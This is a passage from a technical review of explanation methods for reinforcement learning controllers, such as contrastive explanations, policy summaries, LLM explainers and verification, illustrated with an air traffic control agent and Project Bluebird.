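| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiing on slippery ground | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

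(For three lanes at variable speed, the paper's appendix gives slightly under 70 nodes for the first level and an average of 36 for the second.)

Most of the reduction in size comes from replacing the table with a tree. In the largest task, a single tree is about 400 times smaller than the table, and the first-level tree is about 10 times smaller than that. For taxiing on slippery ground, the levels help little, because a user who needs both trees has to read 38 nodes instead of 37. Averages can also hide large trees, such as one second-level tree for two lanes at variable speed, which has 81 nodes.

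The trees stay small partly because people supply useful measurements, such as the distance that would remain if the car accelerated. Rieder and colleagues acknowledge that the largest task needs more of these, and that finding them takes detailed knowledge of the problem.

The paper measures explainability by the number of nodes in a tree and leaves a user study to future work, so it remains unknown whether anyone understands the trees or makes better decisions with them. A tree with 57 nodes contains 29 rules, while a process engineer at the plastics manufacturer REHAU would have accepted 15 to 20 rules for a whole model. An operator has to follow only one path through the tree, which is easier, but that path may include measurements the operator has never used.

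An exact tree also reproduces any mistakes caused by errors in the shield's model. If a real aircraft slides farther on wet ground than the model allows, the shield will permit some unsafe actions and the tree will show them as safe. The taxiing results concern only the shield, because Rieder and colleagues could not train an RL agent for that task without the simulator's code, which is not public.

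Even a perfect explanation of the shield does not show why the learned policy selected a particular action. At the last point where the aircraft can clear the zone, the trees would show that turning either way is safe and holding course is not, but not why the network selected the left turn.

They also can't explain why a network chooses an action that the shield blocks. If the aircraft's network kept choosing to hold course towards the zone, the shield would keep the aircraft safe and the trees would correctly explain why each choice was blocked. The engineer would notice the fault only if the software recorded the blocked choices, and would still need to examine the network or its reward to find the cause.

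## What do human-centred explanation methods add?

An air traffic controller with other traffic on the left will want to know why the network turned left instead of right. In human-centred methods, researchers start from such a question and look for a calculation that could answer it. Many of these methods reuse Q-values and simulations that engineers already have, but what is compared depends on the user's question.

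### "Why this and not that?"

A contrastive explanation compares the agent's choice with an alternative, often one that the user names. Saulières counts 17 works that explain a choice by its expected outcomes. An early example comes from van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*. Their agent crosses a grid while avoiding traps and a monster. It goes up and then right, and the user asks why it doesn't go right until it meets a wall and then up. The proposed method has four steps:

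1. Turn the question into an alternative policy by adding a bonus to the Q-values of the moves the user asked about. The bonus fades with distance from the current state, so the alternative gradually returns to the agent's usual behaviour.
2. Simulate both policies from the current state.
3. Translate the two simulated routes into events a user would recognise, such as "next to the monster". Classifiers trained in advance do this.
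4. Report the events that differ.

The last step, comparing the two routes, can leave out relevant events. Suppose someone asks why the aircraft turns left instead of holding its course towards the no-fly zone. A list of events found only on the agent's own route would include reaching the target but not entering the zone, which happens only on the alternative route. Van der Waa and colleagues also describe a two-way difference, which would include both. If the question is "why not right?", the two routes have the same list of events, so the difference is empty. That answer is correct for the events the classifiers recognise, but if none of them recognises other traffic, an empty difference doesn't mean that turning right is as safe.

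How long the alternative lasts also matters. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) shows the agent's actual route beside one in which it takes its second-best action once, then follows its own policy for a few more steps. If the aircraft held course for one step and then flew normally, its route would look almost the same as the real one until very late, and a user could wrongly conclude that turning was optional. An alternative that holds course for many steps would show the aircraft entering the zone.

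Amitai and colleagues asked lay people to rank simulated cars' priorities among changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants ranked these more accurately with both side-by-side routes and reward decomposition than with either alone. This makes sense because the routes show what would happen and the decomposition shows how the agent values it.

*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) compares maps of the future states an agent expects after its best and second-best actions. For a simulated taxi, the maps showed two different but equally good plans, much like the aircraft's two turns. The maps come with a mathematical guarantee for agents that store their Q-values in a table, but are only approximate for neural networks.

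Van der Waa and colleagues also showed 82 people pairs of example explanations and asked which helped them more. People tended to prefer explanations that covered the whole strategy and gave plenty of information. The participants didn't have to use the explanations, so the survey measured only preference.

### Naming the influences along a path

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, train extra networks called influence predictors alongside the policy. Each one learns how strongly a single source of reward, such as a dangerous object, affects each state:

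U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

This resembles Q-learning, except that each predictor receives only rewards of its own type, c, and ignores the minus sign on penalties. When a user suggests another action, the software simulates both routes, averages each predictor's values along them and describes the difference in words. One such explanation was that the route down passed through regions influenced by dangerous blue obstacles and that "going up feels safer".

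The researchers tested experiential explanations on 81 online participants, who predicted whether an agent would go up or down in three small grids. The first round was set up so that everyone guessed wrong and had something to learn. Both later predictions were correct for 85.71% (18 of 21) of those given experiential explanations, 66.67% of those given average Q-values, 63.16% of those given a heat map of values and 55% (11 of 20) of those given no explanation. Only the difference between experiential explanations and no explanation was statistically significant.

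However, the wording can mislead. Each predictor's score is calculated as if the agent will head for that predictor's source of reward, even when the source is a danger. With the discount factor of 0.5 that the researchers used, an obstacle four moves away scores 0.5³, or 0.125, whether or not the agent would go near it. The score therefore measures closeness to danger rather than the chance of harm. An aircraft flying safely past the zone could score highly, so a high score would justify the wording "passes close to the zone" but not "risks entering the zone".

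The predictors also don't fully account for the agent's choices. The combined predictors correctly predicted its actions 72% of the time, rising to 83% in states where at least one influence was fairly strong.

### What would have to be different?

Operators usually can't retrain a controller, but they may be able to change its surroundings. They might therefore ask what would have to be different for the agent to act as they expected. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) answer this question with a picture.

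A world model is a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The researchers added a reverse world model, which predicts the previous state from the next state and the action, and trained it on the same recordings in reverse order. The user names the action they expected, and the forward model predicts the state it would lead to. The reverse model then generates the scene that should have come before that state, and the user compares it with the real scene.

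The reverse model learns which scenes came before an action in training, but it does not check that the policy would choose that action in the scene it generates. An engineer can check this by feeding the generated scene to the policy.

The experiment randomly assigned 33 online participants to a control group and 37 to a treatment group. They watched a simulated robot fail to make coffee in four scenarios, each with one change to the robot's surroundings. Both groups saw a video and four snapshots, and the treatment group also saw a generated picture next to each snapshot. Participants then identified the cause of the failure by picking one of four objects and one of four descriptions, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

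| Change to the surroundings | Correct with generated pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 27.03% | 3.03% |
| Essential object moved | 86.49% | 33.33% |
| Essential object obstructed | 62.16% | 27.27% |
| Essential object removed | 83.78% | 42.42% |
| All scenarios | 64.86% | 26.52% |

This is a large effect, and the treatment group took no longer and reported less mental effort. But the researchers had trained the agents in surroundings that never changed, so that any change would disrupt their behaviour. The generated pictures showed roughly the original surroundings, so participants could find the cause of a failure by spotting the difference, without learning much about the policy. A third group shown ordinary photographs of the original scene would have tested this. The treatment group also reported more trust in the system, although they had watched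 it fail four times.

Other methods show altered situations without a world model. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) generates images of situations in which the agent would act differently. For the Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship, the images left the ship in place even when the target was the opposite action, a clue to the flaw. *RACCER* (2023) compared its altered situations with GANterfactual-RL's in a study of 153 online participants. Those who saw RACCER's situations correctly predicted 76.19% of the agents' actions, but the study had no comparison group that saw no explanation, so it is hard to tell how much the examples helped.

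### Examples that summarise a policy

A policy summary shows a few selected moments from many runs, to give people an idea of how the agent behaves in general. *I Don't Think So* (2021) describes a well-known method, HIGHLIGHTS, which selects moments where the choice of action matters most. The usual score is the gap between the best and worst Q-values:

importance(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

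At the last point where the aircraft can clear the zone, the illustrative Q-values of 150, 149 and −190 give a score of 340. Early in the flight, values of 150, 149 and 147 would give 3, so the summary would leave that moment out. Like the weighting used for trees, this score can miss dangers that the network underestimates.

Two agents of very different ability can also produce similar summaries if they act alike at the important moments. *I Don't Think So* therefore proposes showing the moments where the agents disagree, which would suit an engineer comparing two versions of a controller.

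People shown examples still have to work out the pattern themselves. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), people understood the agents' priorities better when summaries included reward decomposition than when they did not. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes an approach borrowed from classrooms, in which the examples gradually get harder.

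*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) uses a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to describe in words the pattern in an agent's behaviour. It converts 50 recorded runs into text and prompts the model to summarise them. The summaries largely agreed with those of six RL experts. In a user study, people preferred the summaries to HIGHLIGHTS videos and were at least as good at identifying agents from the summaries as from the videos.

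Fifty runs are few for safety work, though. If the aircraft clips the zone on one flight in 500, there is only about a 10% chance that 50 flights include such a case. A summary could describe all 50 flights accurately and still be misleading about the policy.

### Combining one decision with the whole policy

*xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) combines local and global explanations of agents steering around obstacles in a simulation. The local explanation gives two numbers for an action, its expected task reward and its expected risk. The global explanation is a graph of typical situations and the actions that link them. The method adds the two numbers to this graph.

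The study had 270 participants, a mix of students and online recruits, with 30 in each of nine conditions (three kinds of explanation for each of three safety mechanisms). They watched an agent with and without a safety mechanism while an opponent sometimes forced it to take harmful actions.

| | Local | Global | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, agents with a safety mechanism | 68.88% | 73.7% | 77.4% |
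| Correct answers, agents without one | 48.14% | 60.37% | 60.37% |
| Picked the safer agent, average of three mechanisms | 70% | 84% | 81% |

The first two rows show how often people correctly answered three questions: what the agent would probably do in a high-risk state, why it chose its action, and whether it would reach the goal safely. The 77.4% therefore measures people's understanding of the agents, not the agents' safety or any improvement in it.

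Adding the numbers to the graph raised accuracy by 3.7 points for agents with a safety mechanism, or about 10 more correct answers out of 270. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 4 points worse to 11 points better, so the gain could easily be chance. The combination didn't raise accuracy for agents without a safety mechanism, which are the ones people most need to understand, or help people pick the safer agent. The paper's breakdown gives 40.2% for global explanations of one mechanism, but the 73.7% average implies that this figure should be about 68%.

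The graphs were also not very faithful. For the three agents with safety mechanisms, the graph predicted the agent's action only 32% to 34% of the time. People can evidently answer most comprehension questions correctly while looking at a poor description of the policy. The participants had also watched videos of the agents succeeding and failing, and no group saw only the videos, so the study cannot show how much the graphs helped.

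### What people like and what helps them

The clearest comparison of preference and understanding comes from *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024). In the study, 231 people recruited online each received the rules of the same driving policy in one of four formats: a decision tree, a plain text description, a simplified text or a short program. Participants predicted a simulated car's next moves in four video clips, first without this explanation and then with it.

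People predicted best with the tree. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that people gave about 1.3 more correct answers out of four with the tree than with the simplified text, and 1.1 more than with the plain text. Yet people rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree. They found the program harder to use than any other format. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the four formats.

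People with little computer science experience did relatively better with the simplified text, while those with more experience found it less attractive compared with the program, though only 46 participants reported any experience. Whether people considered themselves visual or verbal learners made no significant difference. Before the task, some participants watched a video of the car crashing and others watched it succeed, with the same policy in both videos. Those who saw the crash had a worse attitude to the agent but predicted its actions just as well.

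The researchers took the policy, a small tree, from a set of human-specified policies rather than training it with RL. This let them compare formats without worrying about faithfulness. A tree fitted to a real RL controller could be much larger, less accurate or both, and the tree format might then lose its advantage.

Towers and colleagues found a similar mismatch with their Ms. Pacman agents. The most effective explanation was a video of the agent in a similar situation during training. A forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps came second, with 34.9% correct answers, but people rated it lowest of the four methods. Preference and performance agreed for SySLLM and for experiential explanations, but a designer can't assume that they always will.

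### Who took part

Apart from SySLLM's six RL experts, the participants in these studies were mostly students or lay people recruited online, not operators of safety-critical systems. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much an explanation would help an operator.

Lay participants know little about an invented coffee recipe or a coloured grid, so the explanation may supply most of what they know. The same explanation could be redundant for experienced operators, as it seems to have been for most of the copper and pulp operators. Participants in the world-model study also took about three and a half minutes per scenario, far longer than an air traffic controller may have.

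None of these experiments asked people to accept or reject a controller's advice, so they leave the question of over-reliance open too.

### Asking questions in ordinary language

*TalkToAgent* (2025) is closer to industrial control. Users type questions about an RL controller for a simulated process with two pumps and four connected tanks. The controller sets the pump voltages to keep the two lower tanks at their target levels.

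The system uses language models in five roles. A coordinator chooses a calculation, and an explainer describes the resulting plots. If a question needs new code, a coder writes it, an evaluator checks it against the request and a debugger suggests corrections.

| What the user asks | What the software calculates |
|---|---|
| Which measurement mattered most? | An approximate Shapley value for each input |
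| What is the agent trying to achieve? | Future rewards, split by type and time |
| What if pump 1 ran at 2.5 volts for a while? | A simulation with that voltage |
| Why not act more conservatively? | A simulation with smoother commands |
| Why not use an on-off controller? | New code for that controller, then a simulation |

Translating words into numbers can change the question. For "conservative", the software moves each command only part of the way towards the RL controller's command. With a factor of 0.3, a change from 5 to 7 volts becomes one from 5 to 5.6 volts. As the formula is written, the RL commands come from the original run, so they don't respond to the new tank levels. A real cautious controller would respond, so this comparison could make caution look worse than it is.

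The researchers tested the coordinator 10 times on 90 questions they had prepared. GPT-4.1 chose the right type of calculation 97.5% of the time when its instructions included examples and 96.6% when they did not. For the smallest model, the figures were 88.7% and 85.0%. Most mistakes involved requests such as "keep the same action", which could fit more than one category. These figures do not measure whether the system's final answers were true.

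Writing new controllers was harder. Some of the code crashed, and some ran but did not do what the user had asked, such as raising a pump to its maximum when a tank was low. The debugger reduced failures, and without it the system often repeated the same error. The evaluator that checks for misunderstood requests is a language model, so it can make mistakes too.

The researchers judged the final explanations themselves and did not test the system on operators, engineers or anyone else.

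Their own examples show how a fluent answer can misstate a calculation. When asked what the agent was trying to achieve, the system said the agent was prioritising the second tank because that tank accounted for most of the expected penalty. But the reward function gives both tanks equal weight, so the large penalty shows only that the second tank was far from its target.

In another example, the user asked about reversing the control action to stop the first tank's level from initially moving the wrong way. The researchers read the plots as showing that this helped the first tank immediately but made the second one worse. According to the system's printed answer, the reversal amplified the problem and destabilised both tanks. An operator who read only that answer would not learn that the reversal had helped the first tank.

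The calculation behind a fluent answer can also be wrong. The researchers found and corrected an error in their Shapley calculation after producing an earlier explanation. The main conclusion still held, but readers could not have detected the error from the earlier explanation's wording.

TalkToAgent shows its plots next to the text, so a careful user could catch some of these mistakes. But people who struggle with the plots are the most likely to rely on the text. Researchers could test this by planting false statements in some answers and counting how many process operators notice them.

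## How should these needs decide which method is used?

When an engineering team can try several explanation methods on the same controller, it makes more sense to start from what the recipient has to do and rule out methods that don't support that task. Picking the explanation that reads best may lead to a bad choice, because people often prefer explanations that don't help them most.

### A selection procedure

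The steps below build on the design cycle in the EXPLAIN Project's guidebook, which moves from field studies to prototypes and then to tests with users.

1. Name the decision that the explanation will support. "Understand the agent" is too vague, but "accept or refuse this turn" is specific enough to test.
2. Fix the time and expertise available, counting only the time that the recipient's other duties leave free.
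3. Decide whether to explain one action, the whole policy or a past event. Baier and colleagues add another possibility, the agent's picture of its environment, which matters when the world has changed since training.
4. Set the faithfulness required by asking what a false statement would cost and whether the recipient could catch it in time.
5. Choose two or three candidate methods and write down what each one can't show.
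6. Test them on the real task with the intended people. Include cases where the controller is wrong, and a group that gets no explanation.
7. Give no explanation if none of the candidates does better than that group's result.

Deciding how faithful an explanation must be takes the most judgement. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. An engineer who follows ten leads and finds one false loses about an hour. An air traffic controller with ten seconds can't check anything, and may base an instruction to a pilot on a false statement. The people with the least time therefore need the most faithful explanations. In practice, that usually means telling them less, for example how close a turn will bring the aircraft to the zone but not the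 agent's reasons for it.

Teams can start testing before the software is finished. The guidebook recommends simple mock-ups when a team is still comparing ideas, and realistic prototypes when it is measuring how well people do a task. It also recommends judging the model and the explanation separately, because fixing a bad forecast takes different work from fixing a bad explanation.

Training can inform people who get no explanation at the moment of decision. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), which draws on observation of air traffic control work and interviews with practising and trainee controllers, concludes that controllers will need training in the strengths and weaknesses of agent-based tools. A controller who has learned in a simulator that an agent handles crossing traffic badly may need no message about it on shift.

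### One unexpected turn, four recipients

The following example is invented, but it uses the aircraft from Mehmeti and colleagues' study, where the agent trained with a no-fly zone that never moved.

Suppose the agent now advises an air traffic controller, and one day the zone lies 6 miles east of its usual place. The aircraft is flying due south down the middle of the airspace, 2 miles short of where the zone's edge used to be. The new zone is ahead and to the left, and holding course would clear it by 1 mile, so the air traffic controller expects the agent to recommend holding course or turning right. Instead, the agent recommends a 5-degree left turn, because it is still following its old route around the zone's usual place. The air traffic controller accepts this turn and the ones that follow, and about 30 steps later the aircraft enters the zone.

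| Recipient and decision | What they would receive | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic controller: accept the turn? | The route the agent would go on to fly, drawn over the current zone, and an alert that the zone is not where it was in training | Will the agent's advice be sound once the aircraft has passed the zone? |
| Engineer: what needs repair? | The inputs and Q-values at the turn, then the same moment replayed with the zone in 20 different places; the agent turns left in nearly all of them | Would training with a moving zone cure the fault, or would it remain for positions missing from the new training flights? |
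| Approving authority: allow, restrict or refuse? | The share of simulated flights that enter the zone at each position, and the results of a test of the alert | What else never changed in training? The target, for one, was always at the bottom centre. |
| Investigator: what caused the entry? | A timeline of inputs, outputs, displayed advice and the air traffic controller's responses, with a replay on the same version of the network | Why did the air traffic controller accept a turn towards the zone? |

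The air traffic controller gets no reason for the turn, because there is no time to judge one. A drawn route is easier to check, since the zone and the aircraft are already on the screen. If the alert is reliable, the software could even withdraw the recommendation.

The engineer has time to experiment, so a replay with the zone in other places is better than a saliency chart. In the chart, tall bars for the zone's coordinates could wrongly suggest that the agent was avoiding the zone.

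Reward decomposition would also be a reasonable candidate. *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility* (2022) describes an aircraft agent whose goal network gives a higher value to turning left, towards its target, while its safety network gives a higher value to turning right, away from it. Showing both values would explain a right turn that looked odd.

This method could fail for the invented event, because a safety network trained with the zone in only one place might rate the left turn as safe. The method explains an odd turn well when the policy is sound, but the recipient doesn't know in advance whether the policy is sound.

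### Several explanations from one record

All four recipients could work from a single record of the flight. It would hold the flight data that an investigator needs, the advice exactly as displayed, the air traffic controller's responses, and the versions of the network and the simulator. Each explanation is then calculated from that record, using settings such as which alternative to compare and how far ahead to simulate.

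Project Bluebird's air traffic simulator supports part of this. According to *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026), qualified air traffic controllers can observe, question, interrupt and replay simulations that an agent is running. A developer could replay the run that puzzled an air traffic controller, so they would at least be discussing the same facts.

Simplified explanations can contradict each other even when they share a record. Suppose the air traffic controller's display simulates the aircraft making the recommended left turn and then holding its new heading. The aircraft clears the zone by about 0.4 miles, so the display marks the turn as safe. In the engineer's replay, the agent continues steering, and a second 5-degree left turn puts the aircraft on course to enter the zone. Both calculations are correct, but only the engineer's shows what happens if the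 air traffic controller keeps following the advice.

Software can catch many such contradictions before anyone relies on the explanations. It would store each statement with its settings and list pairs of statements about the same action that contradict each other. The team would then trace each contradiction to a difference in settings or to an error. In this case, the remedy is to make the air traffic controller's display simulate the agent's later advice too.

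Explanations can be consistent with each other and still miss the same defect. The sentence "left, to avoid the zone", tall saliency bars for the zone's coordinates and a high safety value would all support one another, and all would be misleading. To check for this, the team could train a second agent with a zone that moves between flights, confirm that it steers around the zone wherever it is, and then produce each explanation for both agents at the same moment. An explanation that looks the same for both agents can't reveal that the first one doesn't track the zone.

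A check that takes less work is to explain the rejected action as well. Rudin shows two saliency maps for a picture of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. If the explanation for turning left looks like the one for turning right, it doesn't show why the agent chose left.

An approving authority must also consider that the company supplying the explanations wants approval. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that many different explanations can fit the same decision, so a provider can pick the ones that suit it without anyone noticing. An outsider can at best check that an explanation is consistent with the decision, and would often do better to test the decisions directly. An authority could limit the provider's freedom to choose among explanations by agreeing on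 the method and settings before any results exist, and by running the replays itself.

### Three ways to build the controller

Teams often choose an explanation method after they have already committed to a network that nobody can read. They could instead build a readable policy, or keep the network and prove limits on what it can do.

Rudin makes the best-known case for using a policy that is readable by design. She argues that any separate explanation of a model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be equal to it, and nobody would need the original. A team that uses a separate explanation also has two models to troubleshoot.

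Rudin also argues that readable models don't have to perform worse. When the inputs are structured and meaningful, as the aircraft's six numbers are, complex and simple models often do about equally well. In a project to predict electrical grid failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team could read the results, which helped them correct the data and improved the predictions significantly. In criminal justice, a model with three rules was as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score that uses more than 130 factors to predict whether someone will be arrested again.

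These are prediction tasks, and control could be harder for simple models because one poor action changes the situations that follow. Project Bluebird provides some evidence on control, though not from RL. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, adapted the first course for trainee controllers at NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider. Instructors graded two agents on three half-hour simulations each. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, while Falcon uses an optimiser to search for efficient routes.

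In January 2025 Hawk was unsatisfactory in all four areas, and Falcon passed only coordination, which includes getting aircraft to the height agreed with the next sector. The developers then changed Hawk's logic based on the instructors' written comments. In August it passed coordination, planning and controlling but still failed safety. This fits Rudin's view that people can improve a readable system faster, because a comment about late planning can lead directly to a changed rule. But the results include no second test of Falcon, so they don't show how much performance is lost by using a readable controller.

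Making a controller readable may also limit where it can be used, not just how well it scores. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Mallard, a rule-based agent that chooses from a list of standard tactics. It simulates each plan up to an hour ahead before using it, allowing for wind, slow pilot responses and lost communication. Mallard stays manageable partly because it works in airspace where aircraft follow fixed lanes, so it never has to choose among dozens of headings. An airspace without such lanes would need a different agent. So far Mallard has had only walkthroughs with air traffic controllers and tests in simplified scenarios.

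Readable models also don't always seem more explainable to users than opaque ones. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) discusses user studies that found this, and also found that people regarded a neural network with SHAP explanations as explainable. These findings are about what people perceive, which may differ from what they understand.

**An opaque policy with added explanations.** *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) replies to critics such as Rudin. It argues that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements, yet people rely on those explanations. An approximate explanation can still help someone predict what a system will do and decide when to overrule it. The paper cites a study in which radiologists working with AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions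 when the AI highlighted parts of the X-ray. The highlighting made them more likely to follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones.

Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge other studies in which explanations increased over-reliance or made the team perform worse. The X-ray result probably depends on radiologists being able to look at the highlighted patch and judge it. An air traffic controller can't inspect a Q-value that way. This strategy is strongest when the network clearly outperforms any readable controller the developers can build, and when recipients can check what the explanations point to.

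**An opaque policy within verified limits.** Formal verification uses mathematics to check that a network's output meets a condition for every input in a stated range. For the aircraft, a condition might be that the agent never turns left when the zone is ahead to the left and less than 5 miles away. A proof covers every state in the range, including those that were never tested.

Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini, in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, describe two obstacles to verification. People have to write the conditions by hand, which may not be feasible in complex tasks. Verification is also NP-complete, so the computing time can become unmanageable as networks grow. They therefore use a training technique that collects states where the agent acted unsafely and restarts some of the training from those states. On a simulated grid with six substations,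 this produced agents that broke the operating limits less often. The technique does not guarantee safety, and they leave explanations to future work.

In the invented event, the agent could pass verification if the engineer checked the condition only for the zone's usual position. If the check covered every position in the airspace, the verifier should return the faulty left turn as a counterexample, and the engineer wouldn't need an explanation method to find it. Verifying a condition on single turns doesn't prove that a whole flight is safe, though. That proof also requires a model of how the aircraft moves.

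A readable policy looks like the best choice for a problem as small as the aircraft's, because a few rules about position and heading would probably be enough. If a team has tried and failed to build an adequate readable controller, it should first set verified limits for the hazards that people can describe precisely. Explanations can then help with the remaining questions, such as why the controller behaves oddly inside those limits.

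### Project Bluebird's case for an explainable agent

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* sets out how Project Bluebird could argue that its RL agent is explainable. The claim is that, during a hypothetical supervised trial, the agent's behaviour would be explainable enough for air traffic controllers to supervise it, engineers to oversee its development and aviation authorities to evaluate it. Four lines of argument support the claim:

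| Argument | Mainly for | Proposed evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The parts of the reward account for the agent's priorities | Engineers and the authority | How behaviour changes when the reward's weights change |
| Explanations support air traffic controllers without overloading them | Air traffic controllers | Workload, and response times with and without explanations |
| Monitoring shows when the agent leaves the conditions it can handle | Air traffic controllers and trial staff | Tests at the limits of its competence, and alerts for unfamiliar inputs |
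| Oversight catches problems that explanations miss | The authority and the trial's oversight board | Design records, reviews and patterns in how often air traffic controllers overrule the agent |

This plan is sensible, and it includes the comparison of response times with and without explanations that the selection procedure requires. But it lists evidence yet to be gathered, and it describes the explanation methods themselves as "under investigation".

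The case study also starts from the doubtful premise that the RL agent has completed the assessment based on the NATS course. Later, it says the assessment has been used for rule-based and optimisation-based agents, and treats whether the RL agent should take it too as an open question. The published results cover only Hawk and Falcon, and neither passed overall.

Bluebird's publications on the RL agent mainly concern performance. In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) trained agents in an artificial sector either to turn two aircraft flying at the same height or to change the height of one. In 100 test runs with two aircraft, the agent let them come closer than the required 5 nautical miles once. An agent with a larger choice of turns did so nine times.

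The instructors' standard is stricter than this measure. Hawk and Falcon kept aircraft far enough apart throughout their exercises and still failed on safety, because some of their instructions would not have kept the aircraft apart without further action. Even a perfect score in the 100 runs would therefore not show that the RL agent could pass.

The way this agent gives instructions also complicates any explanation. It learned to turn aircraft 10 degrees at a time, but air traffic controllers don't split a 70-degree turn into seven instructions. The software therefore queries the network repeatedly before the aircraft moves, updates the commanded heading each time and combines the outputs into one instruction, "turn right 70 degrees". An attribution for one output would cover only one of the seven turns. To explain why the turn was 70 degrees and not 80, an engineer would have to examine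 the eighth output, which was no longer a right turn. A record of only the final instruction would omit all eight outputs.

"What if?" explanations would depend on Bluebird's simulator, which has a separate assurance case. In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) set out the evidence needed to show that the simulator is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses. They exclude explainability and safety from this case and don't yet claim that the simulator meets the standard.

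The most direct evidence about explanations comes from Procter and colleagues, who showed air traffic controllers the Hawk and Falcon agents at work. For a selected aircraft, the display highlighted the "relevant" traffic, meaning other aircraft that could come too close. This helped the air traffic controllers find a fault in Hawk, which had marked an aircraft as relevant because a faster one was behind it. The gap was closing at only 12 knots, which they considered "basically nothing". Falcon's display also showed its full plans, which they found useful but "a lot to interpret".

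Seeing more of an agent's reasoning did not always make them trust it more. They became more negative about an agent when it repeated what they saw as poor controlling, which is reasonable. These findings are preliminary.

The same display would be harder to justify for the RL agent. Hawk and Falcon identify relevant aircraft as part of working out what to do, so the highlighting comes from their own calculations. An RL network produces no such list. Software would have to estimate which aircraft mattered, perhaps by moving each one in the simulator and seeing whether the advice changed. The highlighting could look just as convincing, and an air traffic controller would have no way to tell that it was now an estimate.
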